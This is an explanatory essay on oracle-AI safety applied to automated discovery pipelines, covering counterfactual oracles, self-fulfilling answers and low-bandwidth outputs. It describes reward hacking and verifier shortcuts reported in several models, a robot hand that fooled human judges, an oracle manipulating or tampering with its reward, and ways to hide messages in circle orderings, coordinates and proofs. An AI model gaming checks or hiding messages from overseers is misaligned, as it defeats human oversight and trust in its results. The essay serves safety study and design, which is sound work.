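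An ordinary question-answering system's answer can affect the world, and its reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be right. The system can therefore increase its reward by changing the world to match its answer. For example, if investors trust it enough, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt within a week can cause the bankruptcy.

The counterfactual oracle cannot increase its reward by influencing readers in either of its two modes. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them. When the oracle can earn a reward, nobody reads the answer, so the answer cannot affect the world.

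Such a diagram can exaggerate incentives, because it marks every incentive the structure permits, and some of them vanish once the actual probabilities are filled in. It also assumes a perfectly rational agent, but it is useful for sorting designs. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that theorem proving has no path from readers to the reward, because a program can check a proposed proof and the result doesn't depend on who has read the proof.

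### How a pipeline cuts the link

Circle packing has the same structure as theorem proving. The evaluator adds up the radii before any person sees the arrangement, and the sum doesn't depend on how readers respond to the result or use it. A comment inside a candidate might still persuade a reader of something, but it wouldn't raise the score, so selection has no tendency to produce or remove such comments.

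Score-only discovery pipelines protect the score, but they do not separate the answers that are scored from the answers that people read. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers nobody reads, whereas people read a pipeline's winning program because it scored highest. This arrangement is safe against manipulation of readers only as long as the score is final before anyone starts reading.

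A closer precedent in the oracle literature is BoMAI, a boxed myopic agent that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, prints text on a screen and receives rewards from the operator. "Myopic" means that it chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode. If the operator decides to open the door, the episode ends before it opens and any remaining steps earn zero. The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards it is maximising are final.

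Cohen and colleagues note that an automatic reward-giver could replace the operator on simple tasks. They include a person because nobody knows how to write a program that scores, for example, how promising a research agenda is, and they state explicitly that the person is not a safety measure. With an automatic reward-giver, BoMAI looks much like a score-only pipeline.

They also found a gap in their own argument. The reward is final once the operator gives it, but it still exists as a number in the computer's memory. An agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that its reward is what the operator gives or that it is what the memory holds. Only the second hypothesis gives the agent a reason to influence the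 outside world.

Their answer is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Modelling the room alone should take less memory than modelling the room and the world outside it. Given that assumption, and a strong enough preference, they prove that the agent will probably end up with a model in which outside events can't affect its reward. The proof holds only in the limit of long experience, and the algorithm is far too demanding to run. The problem is still relevant to pipelines, because a generator that learns from scores could learn to pursue either a large sum of radii or a large number in the evaluator's output. Both goals lead to the same scores until something tampers with the evaluator.

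### Where readers get back into the score

A pipeline loses its protection when people's reactions become part of the evaluation. Suppose a company uses a pipeline to improve the program that orders its news feed, and scores each candidate by the clicks it gets from a sample of users in a live A/B test. A candidate may get more clicks by making users anxious, and the pipeline will then keep it even though no component represents anxiety. Erasure can't solve this, because a feed that nobody sees gets no clicks.

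Markets raise the same problem. A trading rule can move prices in live trading, but not when the evaluator tests it on last year's prices. A rule that keeps buying a rarely traded share pushes up its price, and if the evaluator values the holdings at the latest price, the rule profits on paper from its own purchases.

The slowest route is for released results to affect the data used in later searches. Suppose that, some months after installing AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, Google's engineers ran a second search and tested the candidates on records from those months. The records would describe machines that the first rule had managed, and perhaps users who had learned which requests it served quickly. The second search would adapt to conditions that the first had helped create. This is what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated retraining, with a whole search replacing each round of training.

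Engineers could limit the effect by keeping the old rule on a few randomly chosen clusters and testing only on records from those clusters, which would serve the same purpose as erasure events. The test would be clean only if users treated all clusters alike.

AlphaEvolve's users can add a language model that grades candidates, and that model is also a reader. Text written to influence it can then raise a candidate's score, even though no human is involved.

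### Frozen, trained and instructed generators

The score rewards the loop as a whole, but the generator inside the loop may have a quite different relation to the score. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which searches entirely by running a finished model, with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem.

The score is not, strictly speaking, a reward for a frozen generator, because the generator no longer receives rewards. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction", but the fiction is useful for predicting what the system will do, since it behaves as if it were still pursuing the reward from its training. The scores it received in training therefore matter more than the score in the current search.

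*ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that simplifies AlphaEvolve to a single language model and can train that model during the search. The training is optional and uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. With a model of about 8 billion parameters, the system reached a sum of radii of 2.635983 on the circle-packing problem, slightly above AlphaEvolve's figure. The program it found reaches that arrangement in about 3 seconds. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) also trains a small model during the search.

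The difference matters when the evaluator has a flaw. Suppose one in 10,000 new candidates exploits the flaw by accident. A frozen generator will keep producing exploits at that rate from the same prompt, and they become common only if the database fills with them. Reinforcement learning makes each successful exploit more likely to recur, whatever the prompt contains. Clearing the database would return a frozen generator to its original rate, but a trained one would still be more likely to produce exploits because its weights have changed.

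An agent told to raise the score is a different case, whether it is frozen or trained. The July 2026 agents, for example, could study ExploitGym's scorer and try again. Such an agent differs from a frozen generator partly in degree, because AlphaEvolve's prompt also contains earlier scores and a request for improvement.

### Training against a weak verifier

Researchers can test whether training on automatic scores produces exploits. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now the dominant way of training models to reason. In this method, a program called the verifier checks the model's answers and sets the reward, which is the role the evaluator has in a pipeline.

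Their tasks are puzzles about trains. The model receives descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound. It has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier applies the rule to the listed trains and checks whether it gives the correct labels. The verifier is flawed because a model can also pass by listing the answers, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", and so on.

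To detect this, Helff and colleagues check each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train0 does not. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

Each model was given 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 4. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. Together, the models took about 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the puzzles and more than 450 on the harder half. Models without this kind of training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took none. Some shortcuts were disguised as rules, with a condition that amounted to a list of particular cars.

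The comparison between models is suggestive, but it can't isolate the cause. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained GPT-5, so Helff and colleagues had to make an assumption about it. The training of the three Olmo models is public and did use verifiable rewards, but two of them took no shortcuts either. The third, Olmo 3.1, was trained this way for longer and took 13.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, under identical conditions apart from the verifier. One copy was rewarded by the simple check and the other by the check with renamed objects. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the simple check kept climbing while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second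 copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

This is one pair of runs, with a small model on one type of puzzle. But the two copies differed only in the verifier, so a weak verifier was enough to produce the shortcuts. The model didn't need a prior tendency to cheat. A generator that trains on scores during the search can learn to take such shortcuts, and a frozen one may have already learned to in earlier training.

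### Which oracle does the training produce?

Arguments about reward describe what a perfectly trained system would do. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein object that training leaves much unsettled. Suppose developers train an oracle on historical data in which its own answers never changed the outcome. An oracle that predicts the real world, including the effects of its answer, would score as well in training as one that predicts a world without its answer. The two would behave differently only once people started reading the answers.

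Performance in training also doesn't show whether an oracle is myopic, meaning that it cares only about its accuracy on the current question. An oracle that cares about its total accuracy over all future questions can match a myopic one in training, but might later steer people towards asking many easy questions. If it cared instead about making as few errors as possible, it would benefit from discouraging questions altogether. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia may well be the default result of training, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

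Even a myopic oracle may face a choice between several self-fulfilling answers. In one of their examples, an event becomes 80 per cent likely if the oracle announces 80 per cent, and 30 per cent likely if it announces 30 per cent. Both answers are honest, but the first has an expected squared loss of 0.16 and the second 0.21, so an oracle that maximises its score will announce 80 per cent, whether or not the event is good. An oracle that only reports its beliefs has no preference between them. They suspect that training would favour the oracle that only reports its beliefs, because the extra calculation needed to maximise the score brings no advantage on historical data.

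Erasure events partly answer this objection because they train the oracle on the same questions people ask, while keeping its answers hidden. The oracle still has to generalise from cases where its answer is hidden to cases where people read it. A circle-packing pipeline avoids the problem because no candidate can change what counts as a good packing. But if the operators moved the same generator to a live test with users, its record on circle packing would be weak evidence of how it would treat them.

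### Two oracles and one hidden answer

Hiding an oracle's answer accomplishes little if people can get another one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been erased. The first oracle might anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

Suppose two counterfactual oracles predict the profit of the company in the example, which would earn 6 if no one read a prediction. Assume that when one oracle's answer is hidden, people read the other's and react to it as before. If the answers are o₁ and o₂, the first oracle's best answer is 4.2 + 0.6 × o₂ and the second's is 4.2 + 0.6 × o₁. Both equations hold only if each oracle answers 10.5. Neither oracle's answer affects the profit used to score it, yet both give the self-fulfilling figure.

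Hudson and Treutlein describe the same problem with two AI companies whose oracles both predict the price of semiconductors. They add that it can arise with a single oracle if its operators are impatient. When an answer is erased, the operators will want to ask again in different words, and the second answer then affects the outcome that the marker uses to score the first.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasure into an imagined world. His oracle plans its answer as if in a world where people always see a blank screen, then shows that answer to real people. No real answers have to be erased, but the oracle never observes how people respond to a blank screen and has to infer it. He suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen. The second oracle remains a problem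 in this design too, because people in the imagined world could consult it.

Pipelines that compute their scores don't have this difficulty. Any number of them can work on the same packing problem without changing a packing's score, which is the sum of its radii.

### An answerer with no stake in the consequences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets out the most prominent current proposal in this tradition, called "Scientist AI." Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts explicitly track uncertainty. The system is meant to explain the world without pursuing any outcome in it.

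This is close to what Hudson and Treutlein call a consequence-blind oracle, one that ignores the effects of its answers. They consider such an oracle ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they say no one currently knows how to train for it. Bengio proposes designing for this property from the start. Whether a large trained system would have it is an empirical question, and the experiments with weak verifiers are a reason for caution.

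One suggested use is as a guardrail, which estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Here the answer again affects the outcome. Nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmful, so false alarms never show up in the record. Finding them would require letting some blocked actions go ahead, at least in simulation, much as a counterfactual oracle needs somebody to test the treatment after an erasure.

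## How much an answer can carry, once and over many rounds

A counterfactual reward removes an oracle's incentive to write a harmful answer. The other main approach in the oracle literature keeps answers too short to do much harm, without changing that incentive.

### Short lists of permitted answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed limiting an oracle's output. In a strict version, the oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". An objection raised the same year was that even "undetermined" can steer people. If a government asks whether a dam is safe, "undetermined" would probably send engineers to inspect it, so an oracle could give that answer to get engineers to the dam.

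A bit is the information in a choice between two options, so a choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits. An answer chosen from three possible replies carries at most about 1.6 bits, while a page of text can carry thousands.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, the designers write a list L of permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release. To allow general answers, they estimate K, the length in bits of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only shorter messages. There are 2ᴷ − 1 binary messages shorter than K bits, so K = 6 would permit 63. Nobody knows the true value of K. A low estimate makes the oracle less useful, and a high one may let a harmful message through.

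In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask a counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle. One of his sample questions asked which of his friends would surprise him most over the next fortnight. People warned that the oracle might end up shaping what he meant by "surprise". He replied that he didn't have many friends to choose from, so the oracle had only "three bits or so of optimisation power" (three bits can pick out one of eight friends).

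Short answers can still be useful. Wei Dai also suggested asking the oracle for the most serious bug in a piece of software. The oracle chooses from a list that pairs every line of code with every type of bug. For 10,000 lines and four types, the list has 40,000 answers, so the choice carries about 15 bits. Experts then search the chosen line themselves. *Contest* also describes how to ask which of a million research projects to fund, a choice that carries about 20 bits. People fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice does better over a year.

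People read these answers before the reward is final, so an answer can still be self-fulfilling. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, is rewarded only for answers that no one reads before the reward is final. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, where the best answer on the list is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

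A bit count also doesn't measure how much is at stake in the choice. Choosing one of four military options conveys only two bits. One contest participant, cousin_it, imagined an oracle choosing from a list of actions, one of which would stop a hostile AI that was about to emerge. The oracle would recommend a different action, letting the hostile AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward. The safety of the design therefore depends largely on whoever writes the list.

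Bits also add up over many questions. Somebody who wants a forbidden program can ask a yes-or-no oracle whether the program's first bit is 1, then its second, and get a 1,000-bit program in 1,000 questions. As one commenter objected, nobody would do this by accident, but a person could do it on purpose even if the oracle had no goals.

### Two safe halves

Suppose people are confident that messages of up to five bits are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. People have checked all 32 answers each oracle is permitted to give, but not the 1,024 combinations the two can produce together. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, a set of messages L can be safe even when L × L, the set of all pairs of those messages, is not.

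Whether this is dangerous depends on when people can verify the first half. If a machine has 1,024 components and one is faulty, the first oracle could name the block of 32 that contains it. Technicians can test that block, reward the oracle and shut it down before they start the second one. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from what the second one adds. But if the ten bits are a password, only the whole password opens the lock, so both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when people read the combined message. A message that leads to their release would give each of them more reward than the right password.

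According to some later discussions, the oracles wouldn't need to communicate, because each could work out what the other was likely to send and act as if they had made a bargain. This is a demanding scenario, since each oracle must have goals beyond its own answer, model the other accurately and trust that the other reasons the same way.

### The narrow channel in a pipeline

An oracle's narrow channel carries answers out to people, while a pipeline's carries scores back to the generator. A score stored as an ordinary 64-bit number usually gives the generator less than 64 bits of information, because most scores are close to earlier ones. The winning program is not limited to 64 bits. At 8 bits per character, a 2,000-character program takes up 16,000 bits, and it would still need thousands after heavy compression.

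A narrow score limits how quickly the generator can learn about the evaluator, but not what the generator can send out. Some pipelines return more than a score. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator also returns written feedback.

One participant in the 2019 contest came close to proposing a score-only pipeline. An oracle would guess the lost passwords to people's bitcoin wallets, and software would enter each guess directly, so nobody would read it. According to the reply, this broke the technical definition of low bandwidth because the set of possible passwords is enormous, but it kept something of the definition's spirit because little of the output reaches people. They learn one bit per guess, which is whether the wallet opened. A pipeline loses this protection when it gives someone the winning program.

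### Twenty-six circles in any order

The circle-packing problem shows how much unneeded information a correct answer can carry. Suppose the pipeline returns the winning arrangement as a list of 26 circles. The sum of the radii doesn't depend on the order of the list, so the generator could list the circles in any of 26! ways, about 4 × 10²⁶. The order alone can carry

log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits

which is enough for 18 letters of the alphabet. If the recipient sorts the circles by their x-coordinate, and by y where two are equal, every order turns into the same list and the 88 bits disappear.

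A message is very unlikely to appear in the order of the circles by chance. If the generator lists the circles at random, any particular order has a 1 in 4 × 10²⁶ chance, and selection can't improve those odds because every order gets the same score. A message would have to come from a generator that tends to write it.

Even after sorting, the coordinates can still carry information. Shrinking every radius by one billionth lets each centre move by up to a billionth in any direction without causing an overlap. If the list gives coordinates to 15 decimal places, each one has more than a million possible values, or about 20 bits. The 52 coordinates together can carry roughly 1,060 bits, while the sum of the radii falls by only 0.000000026.

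Selection works against this second method. If the evaluator keeps all the digits, the same arrangement without the message scores slightly higher and eventually replaces the one that carries it. A message in the order does not lower the score, so selection does not remove it.

### Hidden messages in valid proofs

A mathematical proof can contain a hidden message even if a checker rejects every invalid step. In the contest discussion, a participant proposed having one oracle solve mathematical problems while a second checked the proofs in a formal language, on the assumption that a correct formal proof contains no hidden messages. The respondent, who went on to offer to accept the idea as part of an entry and so was presumably Armstrong, replied that this is never safe to assume. He said he could easily produce valid proofs with messages in them by adding extra lemmas and steps. Readers would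 struggle to tell which steps the proof needed, especially if the main argument had been rewritten to fit around the extra ones.

The same counting applies to proofs and programs. Ten independent lemmas can appear in 3,628,800 orders, which is almost 22 bits, and the choice to include or omit each optional lemma adds another bit. Programs have even more room, in their comments, variable names, unused functions and the last digits of their constants. None of these choices changes the result from a checker that confirms the theorem or an evaluator that runs the program.

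In tests up to 2025, language models could hide short messages in ordinary-looking text when they had an agreed scheme and space to reason through it, but they mostly failed without such help. Newer models may do better.

A hidden message also needs a reader who knows how to decode it. K, the length at which a message becomes dangerous, applies to text that could persuade or mislead an unsuspecting person, which the order of a list of circles cannot do. The more likely readers are a later call to the same model, another AI system or a human accomplice, so the main dangers of such messages are coordination and leaked secrets.

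### Removing the spare room

One remedy is a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each answer. For the circles, that means sorting the list and rounding the coordinates. For a program, software can delete the comments, rename the variables in order of appearance and reformat the code. One later suggestion was to change the canonical form at random, so that a hostile system couldn't prepare for it. A canonical form doesn't standardize choices that affect what the program does, such as its constants.

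Another remedy is re-derivation, in which a trusted program reconstructs the answer from a short description. The recipient could take only a record of which circles touch each other or a wall, instead of the coordinates, and have an ordinary solver calculate the positions. The record has at most 429 yes-or-no entries, one for each comparison the evaluator makes, and very few combinations of entries describe a good packing. With a proof, the recipient could pass only the main lemmas to a separate prover to fill in the steps.

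People can also compare independent answers. A contest participant suggested running two slightly different oracles that can't communicate, reasoning that honest oracles would agree while dishonest ones would lie in different ways. This works best for questions with a single right answer, because two valid proofs of one theorem may look nothing alike, and two searches may end in different packings. Two copies of one language model also aren't very independent, since the same tendency could put a message into both answers.

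These remedies can hinder research by removing details that help people. For instance, researchers noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's ranking function that might have been harder to see if software had rewritten the code into a standard form.

An oracle that returns only checked proofs in canonical form can still convey information, but only through whether it answers each question. The 2012 objection to "undetermined" makes the same point about a single question. One commenter asked whether somebody could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". At one bit per question, a kilobyte takes about 8,000 questions. A pipeline run on 67 mathematical problems reveals at most 67 bits through which ones it solves. If its generator has no goals, the pattern just shows which problems were hard.

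### Resets and one-question rewards

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting an oracle after each answer, so that it would start every question in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. This would guard against plans spread over many answers. In one scenario from the LessWrong discussions, an oracle answers correctly for a long time to earn people's trust, then works a plan into its replies a little at a time. After a reset, it would not know which parts of the plan it had already delivered, unless the questions referred to its earlier answers.

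A reset removes the oracle's memory, but its reward can still depend on later questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore also require an episodic reward, which makes the oracle myopic in Hudson and Treutlein's sense. Without an episodic reward, a single oracle could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together, just as two oracles with five bits each could.

A comment thread on Armstrong's post shows why myopia is hard to train for. A participant called evhub tried to stop copies of an oracle from cooperating by subtracting the average loss of the other copies from each copy's own loss, the number that training reduces. One copy could then gain only at the others' expense. But the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the copy's own answer, so its derivative is zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, follows the derivative, so it would produce the same system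 with or without the change.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion to reasoning from incentives at all, because showing that manipulation earns no reward doesn't show that training will produce a system that doesn't manipulate. He preferred to ask which systems the training would select. That question suits pipelines with a frozen generator, where selection acts on the programs.

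Oracles can also pass information along a chain when the periods they predict overlap. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong gave cousin_it $150 for pointing this out. Suppose an oracle predicts the message that people would write to their past selves a week from now if it stayed silent. During that week, they might consult another oracle, whose answer could depend on a third a week later. If a hostile AI took control months from now, its message could travel back through the chain to people today. The proposed fix was to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has its answer erased.

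### The program database as memory

In a pipeline, a similar chain runs from earlier answers to later ones. A frozen generator starts every call in the same state, as Ord wanted, but the program database undoes this reset by putting earlier output into later prompts. The other conditions largely hold. A frozen generator has no reward to accumulate over rounds, although one trained during the search might, if its reward covered the whole run. The evaluator also scores each candidate before the database can pass it on, which meets Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement to settle one answer before asking for the next.

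For a generator without goals, memory mostly affects the quality of the search. Suppose a program scores highest because of a clever optimiser but also contains a false comment that symmetric layouts never work. The comment survives with the optimiser, and the generator may avoid symmetric layouts in later calls because of it. FunSearch periodically clears its weakest islands, but this wouldn't reliably remove the comment, which would spread with every copy of the program.

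Memory can also let a pipeline combine pieces that look harmless separately. One edit might add a function that nothing calls, leaving the score unchanged, and an edit 30 rounds later might call it. A reviewer who checks the edits one at a time could miss what they do together, just as someone checking each five-bit answer separately could miss a dangerous pair. In a pipeline this can happen by accident, so a reviewer needs to read the finished program as a whole.

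A generator with goals could use the database to leave notes for later calls or spread a plan over many rounds. Without the database, each call would have to carry out the whole plan alone.

### A notebook that nobody scores

Newer systems keep more of their history. LabBook, which Yuan and colleagues published in October 2026, drops the population of competing programs. It logs every program and its evaluation, including the failures, and the model keeps a short notebook in plain language. In each round, the model receives the latest program and the notebook, can look up earlier records, and then writes a new program and a new version of the notebook.

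On the 26-circle problem, the log grew from 79.6 kilobytes after 10 rounds to 581.4 after 50, while the notebook grew from 1.34 kilobytes to 2.26. At round 50 the notebook still holds about 18,000 bits. The evaluator never scores this text, and unlike the programs in FunSearch's database, it passes from one call to the next untested.

The memory helps the search. In a problem about placing 13 points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, the model reached its best result so far in round 33 and did not improve on it for 43 rounds. In round 77 it retrieved the old program, added two new search methods and raised the score from 0.9452 to 0.9473.

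Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect of removing parts of the model's memory. They ran each version for 30 rounds on nine tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. They divided each result by the best any version achieved on that task, then averaged over the tasks.

| What each new call has to work with | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook, latest program, earlier records on request | 0.998 | $0.140 |
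| The same, with the notebook wiped every round | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Every earlier program and evaluation in full | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notebook, latest program and the highest-scoring program | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notebook and latest program only | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| No memory | 0.873 | $0.118 |

The setup in the last row is closest to Ord's reset, and it lowers the score by about an eighth. Wiping only the notebook lowers it by about 2 per cent, a drop small enough that it might be chance with one model and nine tasks. If that result holds up, operators who worry about hidden messages could give up the notebook with little loss in score, though they would still have to strip the comments from the programs they kept.

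## Checking the answers, and answers that exploit the checker

Limiting how much information an answer can contain may keep hidden messages out, but it doesn't make the answer correct. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore also advised on which questions to ask an oracle.

### Which questions are safe to ask

Oracle AI proposals advised asking narrow questions whose answers people can check, understand and reverse. The ideal answer is a proof that is hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle gives a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and people have lost only time. If a government asked how to end unemployment, however, the answer would be a long plan that the government could judge only by carrying it out, and it might then be unable to undo the effects.

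Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom didn't expect anyone to write a general test of the accuracy of an oracle's answers. They considered this problem "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so whoever judges it has to know what the person asking needed to find out.

Score-only discovery pipelines avoid the problem by accepting only questions whose answers a computer can score. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source pipelines on ten problems in computer systems design, such as scheduling jobs and routing data. In their experience, the method works best when the model needs to change only a small, self-contained piece of code and the evaluator can rank candidates unambiguously and with little compute. This rules out most free rewriting of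 database queries, for example, because no general method can determine whether two queries always return the same result.

People also have to settle trade-offs in advance. One of the ten problems was to reorder a table so that a language model processing it can reuse more of its earlier work. The share of text reused counts for 95 per cent of the score, and 1/(1 + t) counts for 5 per cent, where t is the reordering program's running time in seconds. Cutting the running time from nine seconds to one therefore adds 0.02 to the score, as much as reusing about 2 percentage points more of the text. The search makes this trade whenever it can, even if people would not have agreed to it.

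A pipeline builds in only the first of the three criteria from 2012, that answers can be checked. Engineers could understand AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule because it is a few lines long, and they could undo the change by reinstalling the old rule. But other winning programs are hard to interpret, and some checkable answers would do irreversible harm. For example, a program that quickly factored the large numbers used in encryption would be easy to check, since anyone can multiply the factors, but publishing it would expose a great deal of private data.

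The restriction also excludes much of what people wanted oracles for, such as advice on policy or on which research to pursue. Whether people could safely use such answers depends on how well they can judge them without a computable score.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that checking can't make the most important answers safe, because people could not check in advance any output decisive enough to protect the world from other, unsafe AI systems. Such a plan would work through a long chain of effects in the real world, and people who could trace the whole chain would hardly need an AI to find the plan.

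Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no single output has to be decisive, because AI systems could make many modest contributions to safety research and people could evaluate them one at a time. He also thought recognising good research is usually much easier than producing it. If he is right, people can supervise systems that are better at research than they are.

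In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the general rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. He suggested that people take this intuition from NP problems, whose proposed solutions a computer can, by definition, check quickly. Many tasks lack this property. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, for example, but Turing's theorem means that no method can tell, for every program somebody else has written, whether it stops.

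The difficulty of checking can also depend on what the producer hands over. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but someone who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the factors, the check takes a moment. Pipeline designers choose problems whose answers come with all the evidence needed to check them. For most research and nearly all policy, nobody knows what evidence would make an answer that easy to check.

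Christiano's claim fits ordinary work better than it fits the output of a large search. Suppose a search produces a million candidates, ten of which genuinely beat the best known result, and the evaluator wrongly gives a record score to one bad candidate in 10,000. About 100 bad candidates then get record scores, so only about one record score in eleven is genuine. The evaluator is still right about 99.99 per cent of the time, so a test on a few hundred ordinary candidates would probably find no errors.

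People make errors of this kind too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to a grasp. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth. Checking was easy in principle, since a second camera would have exposed the trick, but the judges didn't know they needed one. This supports Wentworth's side of the dispute, because a check covers only the faults somebody thought to look for.

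### Proofs that no machine has checked

Mathematics comes closest to the 2012 ideal, but even there checking can fall behind. In Georgiev and colleagues' work on the finite field Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve found several constructions in three dimensions and Deep Think derived formulas for their sizes, but only one construction had a machine-checked proof. The researchers gained some confidence in the formulas by comparing them with sizes computed for several primes. AlphaProof could produce a formal proof only when the argument was fairly simple and Lean's library already contained every step it needed.

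In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject, and AlphaProof couldn't handle it. The proof gave only an approximate size, so the researchers couldn't compare a formula with computed sizes either. They had to use their own expertise to read the proof, as they did in five dimensions, which made the better result harder to check.

The same problem arose on a much larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, written by a model it has not released. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 28 years. The manuscripts are a boundary case for the 2012 advice, because the questions are of the recommended type but some of the answers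 can't yet be checked easily.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. If a mistake in a definition means that no object satisfies it, any claim about all such objects is true because there are none, and Lean will accept a short proof of it. If a search could write the statement as well as the proof, selection would favour mistakes like this.

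### How candidates have exploited their evaluators

Evaluator exploitation, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score through a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues encountered it while working on 67 mathematical problems and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One source was what they call a leaky verifier, which checks a condition at only a limited number of points when it must hold everywhere.

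A small example shows how such a leak works. Suppose that a function f has to be at least zero everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

passes, because it equals zero at all eleven points. It is negative everywhere else and falls as low as −1. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, since −sin²(1000πx) passes a test at 1,001 points. A sound repair needs a limit on how fast the function can change. If its slope never exceeds L and the points are a distance h apart, then every x lies within h/2 of a tested point. A value of at least Lh/2 at each tested point therefore proves that f is never negative.

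Georgiev and colleagues also mention that candidates could exploit evaluations that relied on cheap language models, because the models' answers were unreliable. In other cases the search drifted towards valid but trivial solutions. They concluded that the verifier's design is critical to the quality of the results.

*Solar panels in mid-air.* A flat solar panel wastes much of the morning and evening light, which strikes it at a shallow angle. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) looked for three-dimensional arrangements of panels that collect more. A language model wrote programs that generate shapes, and a physics simulator scored each shape by the energy it would collect in Boston on one summer day.

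The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels floated unsupported, which let light pass underneath. The score didn't require panels to touch anything. A coding agent, working with a human expert, identified the problem and proposed a repair. The evaluator now starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves to every triangle that shares a corner with one it has reached, and heavily penalises any design with triangles left over. This rules out floating panels but doesn't test strength, so a heavy roof attached at a single corner would still pass.

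The next search again produced very high scores, with slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of each other. To find shadows, the simulator traces a line from a point on each panel towards the sun and tests whether another panel blocks it. With gaps this small, the limited precision of the arithmetic made the test miss the blocking panel, so several panels could collect the same sunlight.

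After further patches, the best design that used no more panel area than the researchers' reference structure, an open cube, collected 2.9 per cent more energy than the cube and about 2.3 times as much as a flat panel. Even a valid design can fit the score too closely, though. Brenner and colleagues chose a single day for illustration, and the search optimised for that day. In another of the winning designs, some panels tilt 19 degrees to the south, which matches the noon sun in Boston on 21 June but not in late December, when it is about 66 degrees from the vertical.

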